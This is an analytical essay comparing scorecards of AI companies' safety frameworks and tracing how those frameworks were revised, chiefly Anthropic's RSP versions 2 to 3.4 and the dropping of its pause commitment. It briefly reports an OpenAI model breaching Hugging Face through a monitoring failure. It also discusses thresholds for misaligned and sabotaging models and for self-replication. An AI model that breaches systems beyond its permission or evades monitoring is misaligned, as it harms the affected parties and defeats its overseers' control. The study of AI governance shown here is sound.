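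A framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on a criterion. It gets 0% for no mention of the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because distinguishing no mention from a bare acknowledgement takes more precision than separating two middling answers. Saying a company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may".

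The study scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements in all. One researcher did the initial scoring for three dimensions and another for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published each score with quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks the graders misread.

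| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
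| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. Companies with the same total can have very different frameworks. xAI and Nvidia both scored 16% overall. xAI did as well as Google DeepMind at identifying risks but worst of the twelve companies at treating them, while Nvidia's scores were more even.

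The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025, so Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### What a company could score by copying its peers

A total of 34% means little without some idea of what is achievable, so Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling". This is the total a company would get, using the normal weights, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria.

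The latest version of the paper contains two figures for the ceiling, 51% in the abstract and 54% in the results and conclusion. They differ because the ceiling for one of the four dimensions, risk analysis and evaluation, is 39% in the results but 28% in the executive summary. With the other three at 47%, 54% and 75%, the average is 54% in the results and 51% in the summary. The 28% is OpenAI's score for the whole dimension, not the sum of the best scores on each criterion in it. The 54% matches the paper's own definition of the ceiling, so it is the better figure to use.

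A framework that combined the best existing practices from every company would score 54%, three times the median. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the frontier group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Cohere, which came last overall, has the top score for explaining how it prioritises the most severe and likely risks.

Stelling and colleagues infer that low scores may reflect what companies choose to adopt more than what is feasible. They also suggest that companies with weaker models can write bolder promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A promise that a company may never have to keep is weak evidence that a frontier developer could keep it.

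The 54% ceiling is probably also a little too high. If graders are sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to pick out the generous ones. The gap between 18% and 54% is too wide for this to explain much of it, but 54% is not a precise target.

### One place in the ranking

Meta came fourth in SaferAI's ranking, with an average of 21.25% across four scores (23%, 27%, 20% and 15%). Google DeepMind came fifth, with an average of 20.5% (22%, 21%, 27% and 12%). Without governance, both companies average 23.3%, so Meta ranks higher because it scored 15% on governance and Google DeepMind scored 12%.

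That lead is about three quarters of a point in the total, and a couple of close grading decisions could erase it. For example, Meta received 75% for its protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, while Google DeepMind received 50%. Meta also received 25% for mentioning a leadership team that resembles a risk committee, while Google DeepMind received nothing. Each difference accounts for 0.39 points in the total (25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so the lead would have disappeared if the graders had given both companies the same scores on these two items.

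In July 2025 Google DeepMind was still ahead of Meta on governance, with 16% to Meta's 15%, according to SaferAI's scores as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). Google DeepMind later lost marks after revising its framework. If it had kept its 16% for governance and all the other scores had stayed the same, it would have averaged 21.5% and finished just ahead of Meta.

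The order also depends on the weights. Google DeepMind did better than Meta on risk treatment, which covers the safeguards. If treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind would score 21.8% and Meta 21.0%. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that a risk committee and a filter against bioweapon requests deserve the same weight, or any particular weight. The study supports the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote much fuller frameworks than Cohere and Naver, but not that Meta's is better than Google DeepMind's.

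### Grading what companies do

SaferAI now grades only the text of the frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also grades the companies' conduct. The newest edition of the index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including dangerous-capability tests, harms that have already occurred, whistleblowing and safety research. The institute drew on public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Five of the nine answered the survey. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond.

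Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
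| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades make some small differences look large. A C+ equals 2.3 on the American scale that the institute uses, and OpenAI scored 0.02 below that, so its grade fell to a C from the C+ it received in the winter 2025 edition. One passage of the report still gives OpenAI a C+, but the institute's table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give it a C.

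The grades for safety frameworks also cover more than the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework, but both received a D-, only one step below xAI, which has published one. The reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams. That may be fair as a judgement of the companies, but it means a D- is not evidence that a company has promised anything in a framework.

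AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focuses on what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored areas such as planning and sharing information about risks separately. Under his planning standard, companies should prepare for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and for safety being hard to achieve. In July 2025 Google DeepMind had the highest planning score of seven companies, at 26%, while Anthropic had 14% and OpenAI and Meta had zero. OpenAI came second in SaferAI's study, so its zero for planning shows how much the result depends on what a grader looks for. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the scorecard in September 2025.

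The Seoul tracker, by Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, uses a narrower standard, comparing what each company published with what it promised in Seoul. On that basis, The Midas Project found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had fallen short. A company can hardly object that this standard is foreign to AI, since it accepted the terms itself. But the Seoul commitments require less than SaferAI does. They require thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, but not a probability of harm or an internal audit, so a company could satisfy the tracker and still score poorly with SaferAI.

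### A rubric that asks whether the company will comply

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way of grading but did not grade any company. The grades in their sample table are only illustrations. Their rubric has seven criteria, which 21 indicators make more specific:

- **Credibility and robustness.** Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and does it allow for uncertainty?
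- **Feasibility, compliance and empowerment.** How hard are the commitments to meet, how likely is the company to comply, and do the people responsible have the power to act?
- **Transparency and external scrutiny.** Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them, and do third parties examine the framework?

Grades run from A for a "gold standard" to F for "substandard". They depend partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes, and a D means that it does not.

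The rubric therefore covers both the text and the company's likely conduct. Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics such as this one. That is plausible for transparency but doubtful for feasibility and compliance. If a company promised to halt development whenever a test raised any doubt, SaferAI would give it high marks for a firm commitment, but graders using this rubric could mark it down because they did not believe it would keep the promise.

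Grading on credibility could also produce different results. Alaga and colleagues do not equate credibility with following current best practice. They allow that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A company could score as high on SaferAI's scale as current peer practice allows and still fall far short of that ideal.

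"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. Outside researchers could grade frameworks in a survey. Experts could grade them, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades, which is called a Delphi study. An auditor could grade them with access to confidential information and key staff. Only an audit would give graders good evidence about compliance. Surveys are easier to keep independent of the companies, but outsiders would have to guess whether a company will follow its framework.

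Alaga and colleagues accept that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to distinguish between six grades. They also accept that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important, although the rubric does not weight them, and that a company may not learn from its grade what to change. SaferAI's detailed suggestions are more useful for that purpose.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

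| Scorecard | What it grades | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Mainly conduct | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Text and conduct | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what the scorecards measure. They found that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind more often used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count safety research and the reports companies publish with their models.

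The Future of Life Institute's newest grades mostly support this explanation. The gap in the table below is the difference between the two letter grades on the institute's numerical scale.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | 0.3 |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D | F | 1.0 |
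| Current harms | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | 1.4 |

Google DeepMind's lead is smallest on safety frameworks, the domain closest to what SaferAI measures. It is much larger on risk assessment, which covers the tests companies ran, and on current harms, which includes incidents and safety benchmark results. Google DeepMind's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from what it does and discloses rather than from what its framework commits it to.

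The scorecards still differ slightly in how they grade the text. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but the institute's own panel does the grading. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that the institute's summer 2025 edition included SaferAI's framework grades. That edition gave Google DeepMind and Meta each a D+ for safety frameworks. A year later the panel put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. It praised the company for matching its security measures to RAND's levels, and criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. Both frameworks had changed by then, so the result may reflect new texts as well as different graders.

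These links between the scorecards also make their agreement less impressive. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but the institute drew partly on SaferAI's evidence, so the same gaps in that evidence may affect both rankings. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research.

### Grading the graders

Stelling and colleagues point out that SaferAI scores the presence of commitments and not their quality, so a company can earn marks for committing to an outside audit and then pick an auditor without enough expertise or independence. But graders using their scale must also judge quality, because a company earns 75% only if its implementation appears "thorough" and 90% only if its approach shows "mastery". A reader can hardly judge either from a policy document. A long, fluent framework may impress graders more than a short one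 that the company follows closely.

The grading is also subjective, as the two sets of governance scores show. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's analysis, so the graders apparently read the same Anthropic and OpenAI texts both times. Yet between July 2025 and the latest version of the study, Anthropic's score for escalation procedures fell from 75% to 50% and OpenAI's from 50% to 25%, while Anthropic's score for assigning responsibility for risks rose from 25% to 50%. The governance totals moved much less, from 48% to 49% for Anthropic and from 38% to 35% for OpenAI. The totals are evidently more reliable than the scores on single criteria because some of the changes cancel out, but a difference of one or two points between companies means very little.

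Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable graders could disagree. They answer that several people reviewed every score and that readers can check the published reasoning, which makes mistakes easier to find. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to examine because it keeps each expert's grades confidential. But its panel has seven named outside experts, whereas SaferAI used only its own staff to score.

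SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 may have earned its marks, but a company advised by its future graders is likely to know what they are looking for. An independent group should have scored that framework. But the conflict has little effect on the wider findings. Without G42, the median is still 18% and the peer ceiling falls only from 54% to about 52%. Most of that drop comes from losing G42's formal risk committee at management level, which no other company had.

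A broader objection is that aviation and nuclear power make poor models for AI. Those industries learned from accidents over decades and can often estimate how likely a component is to fail, whereas AI companies must prepare for capabilities that do not yet exist. Stelling and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose a demanding standard, because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that waiting to learn from accidents is a poor option when the first could be irreversible.

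The objection is strongest for risk analysis, where the peer ceiling is only 39% and suitable methods may not exist yet. It is much weaker for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and companies can adopt established practices.

Companies have mainly complained about the scope of the ratings. When SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, Google DeepMind responded that they did not take all of its safety efforts into account, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in SaferAI's first round, in October 2024, but Meta scored higher in 2025. The first round, which Chow covered for TIME in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (2024), counted all public documents, including research papers and system cards. Meta published its first framework between the two rounds, but the narrower scope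 of the 2025 ratings may also have contributed to the reversal.

SaferAI gives sensible reasons for the change. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Counting every document would also favour large companies that publish a lot. Google DeepMind is right that the score leaves out much of its safety work, but SaferAI was measuring commitments, and a company can stop work at any time if it has not promised to continue it.

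## How the frameworks were revised, and whether reasons were given

Under the preamble to the Seoul commitments, companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Outsiders can check whether a company has done so, because everything they need should be public. The check still requires care, because a single revision can fix one rule and loosen another.

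A correction to a framework fixes a rule that was unclear or did not work as intended, without reducing what the company must do. A weakening reduces what the company must do or makes a duty optional. A change of approach replaces one way of controlling risk with another, so the old and new rules no longer correspond line by line. Companies sometimes tighten rules too, and few people object. Companies have an incentive to present a weakening as a correction or a change of approach.

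To tell these apart, an outsider needs the old version, a redline (a copy marking every deleted and added word), a changelog that lists the changes in plain language, and a rationale. A redline shows even small edits but not the reasons for them. A changelog is quicker to read, but the company chooses what goes into it.

Readers need the full changelog to see what Anthropic changed in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, because the summary on its web page left out a commitment the company had dropped. The summary described "minor updates", including a new general commitment to reconsider capability thresholds whenever Anthropic moved to stricter safeguards. According to the changelog, which is attached to the policy, this replaced a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. Anthropic had decided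 that keeping that promise "would add unnecessary complexity".

### Small words and missing numbers

In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI described what it "would" do. In the August version, it changed "would" to "may" and dropped external testing of its safeguards. Both changes weaken the framework, since saying that it "may" do something does not commit xAI to doing it. xAI could reply that the February document was only a draft, and METR did find conditions for halting deployment in the August version that it had not found in the draft. But if the draft did not count as xAI's framework, the company missed the Seoul deadline by six months. Otherwise, it owed the public a reason for each change.

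Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to version 3.0, later in 2025, is harder to classify. The company broadened the framework by adding risk domains, including harmful manipulation. But it also dropped the twofold speed-up that version 2.0 had used as its measure of dangerously fast AI research, and now refers only to progress substantially faster than "historical rates". It replaced the names of the councils that would review a model with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The competitor clause goes back at least to version 2.0.

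Removing the names modestly weakens the framework, because outsiders could once have asked whether a particular council had met and what it decided, but cannot ask that about an unnamed function. SaferAI lowered its governance score for the company after the revision. Removing the figure could be a correction, since Anthropic has also struggled to define a doubling in the pace of research. It could equally be a way to avoid a threshold the company was approaching. Readers can't tell which by comparing the two versions, so they would need a stated reason, preferably one that mentions the figure.

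OpenAI gave general reasons when it replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them "sufficiently", and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates models and discloses the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that the new version better explains how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the old version had covered in a single sentence. But it disputes that the requirements are stronger, since OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

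The most disputed change was OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its list of tracked risks. In the first version, a model was at the Critical level if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with any.

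Mowshowitz has a point about the highest level, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would surely be capable of severe harm. But OpenAI might still have struggled to measure that ability, and measurability is another of its conditions for tracking a risk. At least OpenAI gave a specific reason that critics could dispute. The subject has since partly returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it.

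### The revisions of 2026

Most of the large developers changed their frameworks again in 2026. Microsoft published a new version in February. In May, OpenAI added a second framework, which includes a chapter on how the company updates, approves and assesses it. Google DeepMind and Meta had also changed theirs by July, when the Future of Life Institute counted both among the companies that had retreated from their pledges to pause. METR's December 2025 survey is the latest detailed comparison to cover Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, any of which may have revised its framework since.

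On 18 August, OpenAI announced the next rewrite of its framework, before it had a new text to show. It cited the breach of Hugging Face by one of its models and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reported the planned rewrite the same day.

The breach was a good reason to revise the framework because it exposed a monitoring failure. But rewriting a threshold while a model is close to it is the easiest way to avoid the consequences of crossing it. OpenAI did not do that with Astra, which it declared Critical on 1 September. Outsiders could be sure that a company had not done so in a future case only if it stated which version of its framework applied to each decision and kept that version online.

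### Anthropic's earlier changes

Anthropic has left the fullest record of revisions. Between September 2023 and July 2026 it published nine versions of its policy, five of them in less than five months. METR keeps its own archive of all nine, so outsiders do not depend on Anthropic to preserve the old texts. As of late May 2026, Anthropic listed redlines showing the changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It listed none for version 2.1, or for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which contained the largest changes.

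The changelog for version 2.0, from October 2024, partly makes up for this. It has eleven headed entries, most with a reason. One explains why a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic had set that threshold as a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for the stricter standard, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests and faster preparation.

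Anthropic introduced the changelog as a list of the most notable changes, but none of its eleven entries mentions the one that later mattered most, a loosening of the clause on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the clause's history. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

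Anthropic did explain why it weakened its security standard for dangerous models in version 2.2, from May 2025. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it was meant to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the threat from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is respectable, and Anthropic published a redline with it. But Anthropic called the revision "minor", and the standard first took effect that same month. That timing is a reason to examine the argument more closely than usual.

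### What version 3.0 took away

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It changed the policy's approach and weakened it in several ways, most seriously by dropping the commitment to pause. In the first version, Anthropic had promised, in bold type, to stop scaling up its models or hold back their release whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and version 2.2 kept a similar commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

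Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic moved protection of the model weights against state-level hackers from the commitments to the recommendations. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

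The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing was poor, but the loss was smaller than it first appears because Anthropic had by then promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, which cover some of the same ground.

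Some deletions came without explanation. Williams and Freund note that the policy no longer mentions nuclear and radiological risks, or cyber operations, which had been under "active assessment" without being a formal category. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer have thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. They may be right, but the Seoul promise covers reasons, and readers should not have to guess them. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one calling it a "comprehensive rewrite" and the other linking to the announcement. A table showing what became of each old commitment would have been far more helpful than a redline, which is nearly useless for a complete rewrite. GovAI's researchers had to produce something like that table themselves.

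### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained unclear, partly because better models exist by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the top level of RAND's security scale is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

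Anthropic added that it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Other companies have defined their requirements that loosely, so they will not need to make embarrassing revisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He maintains that a unilateral pause was never one of the main aims of these policies. His central argument is that the old policy gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, although he does not believe it led to any unreasonable decisions. He argues that without that obligation, the company can describe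 a risk more honestly.

Karnofsky also thinks that ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company best. The requirement to make models resist jailbreaks on weapons questions got busy teams across Anthropic to cooperate, and it worked. Protection against the best state hackers seemed so far off that staff could only try approaches unlikely to succeed or continue with ordinary improvements. He concludes that companies rarely know enough to make binding promises about the distant future, and that a bad promise can divert effort from more useful work.

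Karnofsky's point about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to any safety rule with consequences. A factory that must close if it fails an inspection also has a reason to want a pass, and the usual remedy is to make the inspector independent rather than remove the consequences. The company could have kept the pause in its old policy and let outsiders decide whether a threshold had been crossed. His stronger argument is that the pause would have achieved little, because an ambiguous test result would not have persuaded competitors or governments to stop as well. Anyone who wanted to keep the commitment would have to show that a pause by one company reduces risk even when the evidence of danger is weak.

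### Two new instruments

Anthropic replaced the pause with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company writes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and its riskier internal ones. Unlike a system card, the report gives an overall assessment of risk and the company's reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund found no other frontier developer that explained such decisions in a structured way.

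Risk Reports also record changes in Anthropic's practices. Under the current policy, Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards described in a report or record noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report. It must also review decisions to use risky models internally between reports and disclose any Roadmap goals it missed. One section of the August 2026 report lists the changes to the policy since the previous edition, giving readers a second changelog to compare with the first.

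An outside review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", as judged by Anthropic's executives, its board or its Trust. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The company calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations do this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

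The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic explicitly says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. The Roadmap's strength is that Anthropic archives old goals with their original wording, target dates and outcomes. For example, Anthropic reports that it met its goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks in October 2026. That goal concerned filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes used bounties on its biological weapons filters. Because the original wording is still online, readers can notice the difference and ask about chemical weapons.

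By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. This was an improvement, because launching a project is much easier than securing anything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that on 19 October the company added to the Roadmap a plan for policies on the speed of AI research itself, alongside those on the release of dangerous models.

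Karnofsky concedes that the policy does not force Anthropic to write good reports or set good goals. He expects the pressure to do so to come from readers, who can compare one company's documents with another's. Readers can make that comparison only if other companies publish similar documents, which Anthropic's policy does not require them to do.

### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and fallen behind, kept it but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly and offered something in return. They prefer the last option because a company relying on the clause would be tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

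Although they support the revision, they expect that dropping the commitment will make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so will cause less of a scandal. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a Risk Report that admits to high risk will not attract the same attention. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything comparable. They would have liked more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap goals, or board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have made either promise regardless of what its competitors did.

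The harshest critics had taken the old policy as a promise, or had watched others do so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to, but argues that the company "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on. Some had decided whether to support Anthropic based partly on its commitments. Mowshowitz compares this with an earlier episode, in which many people believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company did little to correct them before advancing it.

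The best evidence for the charge comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger replied that he had only claimed the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

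Hubinger's distinction is a fair reading of the document, which always allowed for revision. It is less convincing as an account of what listeners would have understood, because a limit that a company can change whenever it gets close offers little reassurance. Karnofsky accepts part of this criticism and holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's commitment even when the competitor exception in version 2 is taken into account. Under that exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without protections or was about to, so that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 does not require a competitor to go first. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared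 had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in circumstances that the old exception did not cover.

Critics and defenders agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company held accountable for breaking its word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, had never believed in the policy and asked only that others now update their expectations. Both disagree with Anthropic mainly over what consequences a company should face for revising a promise. If it faces none, people who have to rely on its next promise will have little reason to trust it.

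### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed after five weeks, and three more versions had appeared by July.

| Version | Main changes | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Mostly correction |
| 3.2, 29 April | The Trust may request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Tightening |
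| 3.3, 26 May | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; refined rules for reports on single models | Correction, by Anthropic's account |
| 3.4, 8 July | Another revision of the AI research threshold; disclosure of every redaction; fewer staff see the unredacted report; reviewers may each see only a part | Mixed |

Anthropic documented these revisions better than version 3.0 and briefly explained most of them. It credited readers with spotting the unclear wording that it fixed in version 3.1, which suggests that outside scrutiny of the text can work. Anthropic wrote on its web page that the fixes did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that rewording the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". The difference is slight, but it is another reason to read the longer changelog.

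Version 3.2 answered one criticism by giving the Trust a way to start a review that Anthropic's managers might not want. Version 3.4 strengthened one disclosure rule and weakened another. Anthropic must now tell readers about each redaction, though it notes that its previous report already did this. Unredacted reports, which had gone to all staff with regular clearance, must now go to at least 200 employees. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. That is reasonable, but Anthropic also relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer employees may now see it.

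Splitting a review among several outsiders has a similar drawback. A biologist and a security expert will each judge their own section better than a generalist could, but if no reviewer reads the whole report, none can judge whether the sections together support its conclusion about overall risk.

Anthropic's rule for future changes is looser than its recent practice. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog. The rule does not require advance notice or reasons, though the company has usually given reasons.

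### Does a good explanation satisfy the Seoul commitments?

Suppose two companies delete the same halt clause from their frameworks, but only one publicly explains why. That company has kept the promise in the Seoul preamble to be transparent about changes, and the other has not. Both still fall short of the most important commitment, in paragraph IV, which requires companies to refrain from developing or deploying a model whose risk they cannot keep below their threshold. Explaining why a company dropped that commitment does not fulfill it.

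The reasons a company gives for a revision also matter, because the preamble allows for changes as the science develops. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests fits that description, but its points about slow governments and less careful competitors concern politics and business. The text supports a strict reading, since it makes no exception for slow regulation. A strict reader could also say that the signatories already knew about competition when they made an unconditional promise in Seoul. A more generous reader would answer that the summit's hosts hoped regulation would follow, and that a company could fairly reconsider once it was clear how slowly that was happening.

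An explanation is useful even when it does not excuse the change, because outsiders can test it. Security experts can examine Anthropic's claim that one company cannot reach RAND's top security level, and observers can compare with events its forecast that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers in charge. Nobody can test the reasons for a silent deletion. If critics treated announced and unannounced weakenings alike, companies would also learn to make their changes quietly. This is a good argument for Mowshowitz's approach, which gives credit for candour but still counts the promise as broken.

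On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up the pause commitment, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. In the essay behind both reports, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

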